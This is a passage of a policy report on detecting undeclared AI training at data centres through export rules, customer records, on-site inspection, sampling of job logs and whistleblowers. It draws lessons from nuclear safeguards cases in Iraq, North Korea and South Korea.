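The Commerce Department's monitoring systems detected suspicious activity in 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The joint statement announced no charges, although the investigation had been running for about two years by then.

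### Renting chips abroad

Sending restricted chips to China without a licence is illegal. Until November 2026, the law was much less clear about renting them to a Chinese customer from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

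In 2023 the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether this covered renting, and demand for chips grew quickly in Southeast Asia. The bureau now says the 2023 rule always covered renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It describes the earlier position as unsettled and notes that the bureau itself had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. A Chinese company's name in a data centre's old rental records therefore doesn't prove smuggling. The inspector would need to know what the company rented, when, and whether anyone lied about it.

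A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips if a party knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

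"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. The export rules calculate this for each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For one of Larkfield's accelerators, that is:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

A customer would therefore pass 12 million with just over 750 accelerators, less than 4 per cent of Larkfield's cluster. That share is too small to stand out in the site's totals, so the customer's identity has to come from Larkfield's records.

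The rule makes it risky for a company not to ask who will use the computing power, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. A buyer's refusal to answer is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The licence requirement also applies if an intermediary rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company, so the inspector can trace the finished model as well as the rental contract.

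Like the banking rules, the new export rule adds related activity together. It counts capacity across "linked data centers", so a provider can't count each building separately, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). This is the closest thing in force to a rule against structuring in AI computing. But it is meant to control who uses American chips, so it would not help an inspector find a hidden developer that was American or European.

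### The cost of sharing customer records

Customers have good reasons to object to having their records shared. A list of a developer's large jobs could show when it is preparing a new model and roughly how big that model will be. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop AI, so sharing records between providers could give them an early view of a competitor's plans. A central database would avoid that problem but would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies.

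Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers. This would protect honest customers, but it could hide the links an inspector is looking for. If Larkfield's three customers each had their own identifier, nobody could tell from the shared records that one person controlled them. Each beneficial owner would therefore need a single identifier that every provider uses. A regulator should keep the list that connects identifiers to people, since providers compete with each other.

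Requiring reports only for jobs above a minimum size would spare most customers. A job of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 accelerator-hours on Larkfield's chips and would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so a threshold at that size would keep students, individual researchers and most small businesses out of the records. The regulator would need only the identifier, the dates, the accelerator-hours and the three measurements in Seferis and Fist's method, and could ask for more if related jobs added up to a suspicious total. Providers would still have to check who owns their smaller customers, because someone could otherwise avoid being recorded by renting through enough small customers.

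Mistakes would also harm legitimate customers. A start-up that shares an investor with another customer might lose its booking while Larkfield investigates, and 90 days is a long delay in AI development. Customers might move to providers in countries with looser checks, although the American export rule shows that a government can attach conditions to the chips wherever they are. Small providers would find the work harder than large ones, because they have fewer staff to trace owners and payments.

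These drawbacks seem acceptable if providers report only large jobs to a regulator, but they would be much harder to justify if providers had to share all their customers' records with each other. The narrower system would also give an inspector most of the information needed in the Larkfield example: the owner behind the three companies, who paid them, and how much computing power they used in total.

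## Inspecting sites, sampling records and hearing from staff

Energy bills, power readings and customer records can give an inspector good reasons to doubt Larkfield's registration. To settle the matter, someone usually has to visit the data centre, check its job records and talk to its staff. Most of this needs no new technology, but few AI laws give anyone the right to do it.

### The order of an inspection

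The inspector should secure the records first, because most of the later steps depend on them. Larkfield's scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, logs who submitted each job, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. The inspector should order Larkfield to stop deleting old logs and should copy them, along with power readings, purchase records and door-entry records. If Larkfield objects to handing over copies, the inspector can record a hash of each file instead, which would reveal any later change.

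Next, the inspector should count the accelerators and check them against the register in both directions. Searching the site for each registered chip shows whether any are missing, and looking up the serial numbers of the chips in the racks shows whether any are unregistered. The inspector should also have a random sample of the chips run a short calculation, because a label is weak evidence of what is inside a machine. In the server-smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants moved real labels onto dummy machines.

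Floor plans and power feeds help the inspector find rooms that the company hasn't mentioned. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 4,000 unlisted accelerators would draw about 5.6 megawatts, and a storage room wouldn't need a power feed or cooling of that size. The inspector can trace each main cable from where it enters the building and ask what it supplies. The drawings Larkfield filed for its building permit may be more reliable than a plan it prepares for the visit.

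The inspector then draws a random sample of job records and re-runs some of the jobs on a machine that Larkfield does not control.

Staff interviews come last, so the inspector can ask about particular jobs and rooms. The inspector should choose people from the staff rota, see them one at a time and ask them all the same concrete questions, such as what was running in a certain hall in the second week of March and who asked for it. If two engineers name different models, one may have misremembered, but the inspector knows which records to check. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to arrange but say they may not work, because accomplices may lie well. Waiting until the end also gives staff time to agree on a story, so a few short interviews on the first day are worthwhile.

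### What a random sample can prove

The formula used earlier for network traffic also works for job records. With *n* random checks and a fraction *f* of false records, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 2 per cent of Larkfield's records are false and the inspector checks 150. Each check has a 98 per cent chance of landing on a true record, and the chance of that happening 150 times in a row is about 5 per cent:

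1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, the inspector needs to check roughly 3 ÷ *f* records, where *f* is the fraction that are false. If 1 per cent are false, that means checking about 300.

The inspector has to secure the records first and then choose the sample, because otherwise Larkfield could alter the records it expected to show. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 150 checks have a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

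A bigger problem is that jobs vary enormously in size. Suppose Larkfield's log lists 50,000 jobs, and the only false entry labels a training run of 5.6 million accelerator-hours as inference. A random sample of 150 jobs would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including that entry.

The inspector can avoid this by sampling accelerator-hours instead of jobs, picking a chip and an hour at random and asking what the chip was doing then. The hidden run took up 13 per cent of Larkfield's 43.2 million hours, so 22 picks would have a 95 per cent chance of landing on it at least once. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample a company's dollars instead of its invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to come up.

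### Jobs missing from the records

If Larkfield left the hidden run out of its log, every remaining record could be true. The inspector would then find no false records, however many they checked.

Compute accounting fills this gap because the total comes from the number of chips, not from the log. If the site could have supplied 43.2 million accelerator-hours and the logged jobs add up to 37.6 million, Larkfield has to explain the other 5.6 million. If it says the chips were idle, power readings from the part of the building that houses them would test that claim, because idle chips draw much less power than chips that are training.

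Larkfield could instead make the totals match by exaggerating how long its other jobs took. To absorb 5.6 million hours, it would have to overstate them by an average of 15 per cent. An inspector would struggle to prove that about any single job, because software runs at different speeds for many reasons. But honest errors go in both directions, while these would all go the same way. If the inspector's estimate for one job is typically wrong by 20 per cent, the average over 150 jobs is typically wrong by only:

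20 ÷ √150 ≈ 1.6 per cent

An average overstatement of 15 per cent would be obvious. But the inspector's own estimates must not be consistently too high or too low, as they could be if jobs run more efficiently on a small test machine than on a large cluster.

### Re-running a job

Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To test a declared run, the inspector picks one checkpoint at random and loads it onto a trusted machine with the code and data that Larkfield says it used. The machine then trains the model to the point where Larkfield saved the next checkpoint. If the new parameters match that next checkpoint, Larkfield probably did that part of the training as it described.

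Repeating the training between two checkpoints takes only a small fraction of the original computing. If Larkfield saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints during its run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the training between two consecutive checkpoints took 8 × 10^21 FLOP. A machine with 256 of the same accelerators could repeat it in about 22 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The inspector would also learn how fast the job runs, which would help settle the argument over utilisation.

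The two sets of parameters may differ slightly even if Larkfield is honest, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change from one run to the next. The inspector therefore has to decide in advance how close a match must be. A dishonest operator might also supply code and data designed to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting this among the unsolved research problems.

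The trusted machine is another obstacle, because Larkfield must be confident that it won't leak the model and the inspector must be confident that Larkfield hasn't tampered with it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that some of the computing involves military secrets. A national regulator dealing with an ordinary company might be able to verify compliance sooner.

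### Why visits should be unpredictable

Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model an inspector who cannot check everything and an operator who decides whether to break the rules. If the inspector always visits Larkfield on the first day of the quarter, Larkfield can start a hidden run the next day, finish it about 12 days later using the whole cluster, and have 11 weeks to clear up before the next visit. If the inspector picks one day in 90 at random, the visit has a 13 per cent chance of falling during the run. Visiting on six random days would raise the chance of at least one visit during the run to 59 per cent.

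Whether this is enough depends on what Larkfield could gain or lose. Let *G* be its gain if it escapes, *F* its loss if the inspector catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay on average if:

p > G ÷ (G + F)

Suppose the hidden run would be worth $10 million to Larkfield. If being caught cost Larkfield $1 million, the largest penalty in Illinois for a first violation, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 91 per cent to deter the run. If being caught cost $70 million, one random visit a quarter would be enough.

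A sensible inspectorate would announce how often it visits but not when, so that operators know the risk but can't plan around it. Larkfield could still spread the hidden run over all 90 days on a small part of the cluster. Every visit would then fall during the run, but the inspector would have less to notice on any one day. Good records also make each visit more useful, because an inspector who arrives in June can ask what the chips were doing in April.

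### What access the AI laws give

Only one of the powers described here clearly lets officials enter a data centre, and it covers only some sites in Europe.

| Power | Who checks | What they can examine | Entry to a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 75a | AI Office | Premises, records and staff explanations | Yes, for certain AI systems, at the operator's premises in the EU |
| EU, Articles 91 and 92 | AI Office or its experts | Documents, then the model itself | No stated right |
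| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No stated right |
| Voluntary commitment of September 2026 | Auditor chosen by the company | Internal safety controls | None described |

Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Article 75a* has let officials enter an operator's business premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection. They can also order the operator to keep data, which covers the first step of Larkfield's inspection. They must inform the national authority beforehand, but the article does not explicitly require them to warn the operator, so a surprise visit seems possible.

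If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is needed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the inspection power, also allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A company with a turnover of €730 million a year could owe up to €100,000 for each day it refused an inspection.

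The European Commission's *Article 75* limits this power mainly to AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Larkfield would probably be covered if it sold Europeans a chatbot based on its own model and its data centre were in the EU. If it only rented out chips, it would not appear to be an "operator" under the Act. A developer that trains in another company's building might also avoid inspection there, because the article covers the operator's own premises.

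The duty to report training above 10^25 FLOP is in a different part of the Act, which deals with models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the office can use in turn. It can request documents, evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, and finally require changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

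The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions source code among the things an evaluation can examine, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the officials tested.

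But an evaluation starts with a model officials already know about, so it is a poor way to find a hidden one. If officials came across undeclared training during an Article 75a visit, they could probably use the evidence, because the article lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the whole Act. They may not make many such visits, though. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

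The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a large developer has followed its safety framework and published the required documents. The Act published by the Illinois General Assembly lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this. The developer can insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and take no notes or copies. This would bring the auditor into the company's offices but gives no right to walk through its server halls. If a developer's framework promised a safety assessment before every large training run, the auditor could reasonably argue that the job logs were necessary. The state would receive only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

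The White House and leading AI companies agreed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. The companies promised to set up internal safety controls, have an outside auditor review them, and appoint an independent board committee to read the results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the commitment's flexibility but points out that it does not define the government's powers. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to penalise a company after it broke its public promise, but that would not give inspectors access to the company's sites.

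### Who chooses the auditor

In Illinois and under the voluntary commitment, the company chooses its own auditor. Illinois also requires the company to pay for the audit, but it bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and doesn't allow payment to depend on the result. An auditor may still be lenient with a company to be hired again the next year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers followed 473 plants for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system.

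Under the new system, each plant received a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

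The trial changed several things at once, so we can't attribute all of its success to random assignment and central payment. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they would be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney the next week and find much the same smoke, but a training run leaves nothing to measure once it has finished. The closest equivalent would be for a second team to re-run some of the jobs the first auditor approved.

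Even so, the trial is a strong argument against letting AI developers choose their auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it would need few new arrangements to add audit fees to that charge and assign auditors from an approved list. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified auditors who don't already work for one of the companies.

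### What outsiders can see

Cameras outside a data centre can reveal equipment that is missing from its permits. In August 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the partly built DataOne data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The footage showed at least 45 of the site's 62 gas-powered generators running at once, according to Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* (2026). The state's environmental agency said that it had issued no permits for generators there and was not reviewing any applications.

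A former federal Environmental Protection Agency official said the company was violating federal law. This is still an allegation, because the state agency had not yet decided whether the site complied with the rules. DataOne says it is committed to meeting all permit requirements.

The footage let anyone compare the number of hot generators with the number of permits. Like any heat image, it could not show what the chips were computing for Microsoft, which uses the site through another company, Nebius.

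At Larkfield, satellite pictures taken over several months could show when the company put up a new building or added cooling equipment. If the number of chips on its register stayed the same, an inspector would have reason to ask why. A thermal image might show a supposed storage building giving off megawatts of heat, which would be good grounds for a visit. Harack and colleagues say this kind of observation can reveal a country's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in computing or power, but is of limited use for learning what the computers are doing.

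### Employees who come forward

An employee may know about a hidden training run that no camera or meter would detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods ready to use now, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18 per cent with ten people and 64 per cent with 50. But colleagues influence each other, so fear or loyalty could keep all 50 quiet.

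Illinois bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of its AI law or a serious danger to the public. These employees can report to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made the report each month on the investigation.

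These protections would miss many of the people most likely to notice undeclared training. They cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who installed unlisted chips would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. So would anyone at Larkfield, because its declared model is far too small to make it a frontier developer. Undeclared training is also not itself a violation in Illinois, so the employee would have to connect it to something that is, such as a broken promise in the safety framework.

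Many employees may not realise there is anything to report. An engineer at Larkfield could work on a second model for months without knowing that the registration lists only one. A regulator could require companies to show their technical staff the list of declared training runs. This would cost almost nothing and make it harder for managers to pass off undeclared work as routine.

### The risk to trade secrets

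Companies have good reason to worry about what an inspector might take away. A trained model can be very expensive to develop yet fit on a few storage drives. Job logs, like the customer records discussed earlier, could reveal a company's plans. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power among those who carry it out.

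Counting chips and following cables reveals almost nothing about a model, while re-running a job involves the parameters, code and training data. An inspector should therefore start with the least revealing checks and re-run jobs only if those leave questions open. The trusted machine could stay in Larkfield's building with no outside connection and report only whether the results matched. Neither side would then have to let the other take a copy away.

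European rules offer some protection against leaks by outside experts. Before appointing one to evaluate a model, the European Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can keep information secure. The company can also object if it doubts the expert's independence.

Illinois protects the company's secrets further by letting it ban notes and copies, but an auditor who can't keep any records will struggle to tell whether a job log has changed since the last visit. Letting the auditor keep hashes of the logs would be a better compromise. Trade secrets justify controlling what leaves a data centre, but with precautions like these they are a weak reason to keep inspectors out.

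## Declared nuclear sites that hid undeclared work

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long had the right to enter the sites they check, a right most AI inspectors lack. Iraq and South Korea still did unreported nuclear work inside facilities the agency was inspecting. North Korea appears to have left plutonium out of the account it gave when inspections began.

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and chemists separate it from the used fuel in a step called reprocessing.

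Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They give the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of their material and sites, which inspectors check. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the listed material and sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities.

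### Iraq before 1991

Iraq declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its Tuwaitha research centre, and inspectors visited them twice a year. The inspected areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest of the site, but the IAEA had no firm information.

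Iraq was doing enrichment and weapons research elsewhere at Tuwaitha. It later told the IAEA that nearly all its work on a chemical method of enrichment took place there. Iraq also had an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some of it from abroad and some a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser.

Iraq also misused the facilities that inspectors did visit. It secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in a declared reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs. France put the amount at 3 grams in the IAEA's Board of Governors, while later accounts give 5 or 6.

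Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a weapon from the enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, according to statements recorded by the IAEA. Iraq had listed the fuel accurately, but it could still change its plans for the fuel between inspections.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. Iraq first said it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants and weapons sites, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of agency findings.

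By the time inspectors arrived in May, bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and Iraq had stripped the buildings and scattered debris to hide the evidence. The inspectors found a better clue at Tarmiya, where the electricity supply was far too large for the declared use, making transformers. The same clue would not expose Larkfield, because its registration accounts for its power use.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraq digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project, who had worked on enrichment with huge magnets, helped identify what Iraq had been doing. In June an inspection team arrived unannounced at a military camp and was refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles carrying the enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment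 programme on 7 July.

On 18 July the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Inspectors later had more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and some 1,900 pieces of equipment destroyed. Canada warned the Board that such a strong response had been possible only because Iraq had started a war and lost it, according to the IAEA's record of the debate. The agency could not expect its inspectors to have the same powers in the next case.

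### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country sent the agency its first list of nuclear material that May. The list included a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Nyongbyon, which the government called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, extracting a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

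The International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency did not establish how much more at the time, and its chemical evidence was consistent with either grams or kilograms.

The evidence came from samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste from making it. The composition of each depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that North Korea had both plutonium and waste that it had not declared. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times.

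The inspectors therefore wanted to find the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Satellite pictures supplied by another country showed two likely places. Agency officials had already visited one of them, a building they were told had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

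The agency first tried to arrange an informal visit, then formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. It had never demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. Blix replied that military equipment could not exempt a site from inspection, and offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

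On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the Board found it in breach for denying access to the sites and to further information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Board could make this finding without proving how much plutonium was missing. It also stated that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material to weapons.

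The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which voted on it on 11 May. Thirteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations. The inspectors still didn't get into the two sites, and North Korea went on to test nuclear weapons. The agency had detected the discrepancy within a few months of its first inspection, but it couldn't make North Korea explain it.

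### South Korea in 2004

South Korea has had a safeguards agreement since 1975. It declared a research reactor in Seoul and told the agency in July 1981 that it was moving a small fuel assembly there. Much later, it assured the agency that laser research at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute did not involve nuclear material.

Scientists had in fact irradiated the assembly, which contained about 2.5 kilograms of uranium, and dissolved it in April and May 1982 to study how to separate the plutonium. At the end of May, South Korea reported that the assembly was still in the reactor. The following year, it told the agency that it had discarded an unirradiated assembly.

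In 2000, scientists at the institute used lasers to enrich uranium. They made only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. They used undeclared uranium metal that the institute had made in the 1980s. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments and that the government learned of them in June 2004. If so, the people responsible for an accurate declaration did not know what the scientists were doing. The same could happen at an AI company with several research teams.

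The agency found evidence of part of South Korea's undeclared work years before the country acknowledged it, although governments and news reports often describe the case as voluntary disclosure. In November 1997, samples from the Seoul reactor site contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The agency was cautious because the technique was fairly new. When asked in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. It acknowledged the 1982 experiment only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the result.

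South Korea's government twice refused requests from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to visit its laser centre. In March 2004, after a new agreement with the agency took effect, the government let inspectors in but did not let them take samples. It disclosed the laser enrichment that August. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes these events in detail.

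After the disclosure, South Korea gave inspectors access to people, sites and dismantled equipment. The Board called the failure to report the work a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant, there was no sign the experiments had continued, and South Korea had cooperated (IAEA, 2004). It made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

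Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that this was a free pass. It quotes David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, as saying that some of the uranium was close to bomb-grade and that somebody must have wanted the ability to make weapons. The peak enrichment was close to bomb-grade, but the average was not.

The complaint about a double standard is harder to dismiss. In 1991 Germany and France rejected Iraq's excuse that it had only a few grams of plutonium, because what mattered was honest reporting. By that reasoning, South Korea's small quantities should not have counted for much either. There was still good reason to treat the countries differently, since Iraq had a large weapons programme and obstructed inspectors. But the Board could have found South Korea in breach and responded mildly because it had cooperated.

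### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require. Larkfield's registration would be correct if its chips and its declared training run were as described. It would still be incomplete if Larkfield had also trained a second model that it should have reported.

Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by going through it item by item, but to test whether it is complete they need evidence from elsewhere, such as satellite pictures, samples from unlisted rooms or tips from staff. North Korea's objection to foreign intelligence mattered so much because inspectors who could use only what a government gave them would struggle to find anything it had omitted.

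The safeguards agreements already required countries to declare all their nuclear material, but the agency began to use that requirement more actively after Iraq. Blix described the demand for a special inspection in North Korea as part of asserting the agency's rights.

Inspectors will always be less certain that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. After years of inspections with exceptional powers, the agency still cautioned that finding "no indication" of banned activity in Iraq did not prove there was none. Someone inspecting Larkfield for undeclared AI training would have to give a similar caution, even after checking every room and job log.

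### The Additional Protocol

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, traces the next reform to the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea. The agency started a programme to strengthen safeguards in 1993 but missed its 1995 target for putting it in place. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a country can adopt alongside its safeguards agreement.

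The Protocol requires a country to declare more of its nuclear-related activity, including some facilities that hold no nuclear material, such as buildings next to a nuclear plant. It would have obliged Iraq to account for much more of Tuwaitha than the quarter that inspectors visited. South Korea disclosed the laser experiments when it submitted its first declaration under the Protocol.

The Protocol also lets inspectors visit more places, and they visit suspect sites much more often than under the older agreements. A special inspection is politically difficult to demand because it amounts to a public accusation, while a visit under the Protocol can be a normal part of checking a declaration.

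Inspectors can take environmental samples on these visits, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their composition. The agency was already taking such samples at the Seoul reactor in 1997, before South Korea adopted the Protocol, but the Protocol allows sampling in more places.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failures of safeguards that include the Protocol. That is encouraging, but the system has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a programme that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

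### The limits of consent

The Protocol applies only to countries that agree to it, and a country with something to hide has an obvious reason to refuse. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 182 countries with comprehensive agreements, and 45 of them had no Protocol in force.

Even with the Protocol, the agency may be unable to confirm that a country's declaration is complete. According to a 2026 statement to the Board, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. It was still evaluating 63 others that had adopted the Protocol, or 46 per cent of the total.

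A government can also stop cooperating. Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). After military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran sent no reports on its nuclear material, and by early September it had admitted inspectors to only one safeguarded facility, the Bushehr power plant, according to another IAEA report (2025). In November the agency's director general said that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025).

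An AI treaty would have the same weakness. A national regulator is in a stronger position, because a company can't opt out of the law in the country where it operates. But the regulator may still need permission to enter a data centre, as the agency did at the South Korean laser centre. The company could also move its training to a country with weaker rules.

### What a finished computation leaves behind

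The particles at the Seoul reactor were still there 15 years after the experiment. South Korean officials said that no operating records remained, but the agency's analysis dated the experiment to 1982 or earlier. An inspector at Larkfield 15 years after a hidden training run would probably find different chips, and even the original chips would not show which model they had trained.

An inspector therefore can't measure accelerator-hours afterwards, as the agency can measure uranium. The evidence of training is mainly job logs, power readings, saved checkpoints and the finished model. The operator controls most of these and could delete them in far less time than it takes to bury 1,000 cubic metres of waste.

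The finished model is the most direct evidence, but it is easy to copy and move. If the inspector found an undeclared model on a Larkfield server, the company could claim to have copied it from somewhere else. The inspector would need logs, checkpoints or witnesses to show that Larkfield had trained it.

Copying also makes a violation harder to undo. Once inspectors removed the plutonium from Iraq, Iraq could not use it again. A regulator could stop further training of an undeclared model and forbid Larkfield to use it. But even if Larkfield deleted the model in front of an inspector, the company could still have another copy.

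Nuclear inspectors also face gaps in the evidence. South Korea had dismantled the laboratories where it made uranium metal, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had produced. It had to rely partly on records, as an inspector of AI training would.

Comparing different traces of the same activity, which exposed the mismatched samples in North Korea, might also work for AI. For a declared training run, the inspector could check whether the checkpoints, job log, power readings and electricity bill agree, as they should. If the power readings showed 30 days of training and the checkpoints accounted for only 20, the other 10 days might have gone to training another model. Larkfield could rewrite its own logs, whereas North Korea could not alter samples the agency had taken, so the comparison would be stronger if an outsider held some of the records.

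Nuclear and AI rules also differ in what a declaration must include. South Korea had to report even small laboratory quantities of nuclear material, so there was no doubt it had omitted something. AI laws generally apply only above a threshold, so Larkfield could lawfully leave out a run of 10^24 FLOP. During the debate on Iraq, Germany's representative pointed out that the agency might have exempted the few grams of plutonium if Iraq had reported them. An AI regulator could copy this approach by requiring registered sites to list every run above a low limit, then exempting most runs from further checks. Honest companies would have more paperwork, but omissions would be much easier to prove.

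### Baker's case for learning from nuclear verification

Mauricio Baker argues in a 2023 paper that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare for it. Nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so disclosing data centres should be no harder. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no more than what countries accept for nuclear safeguards.

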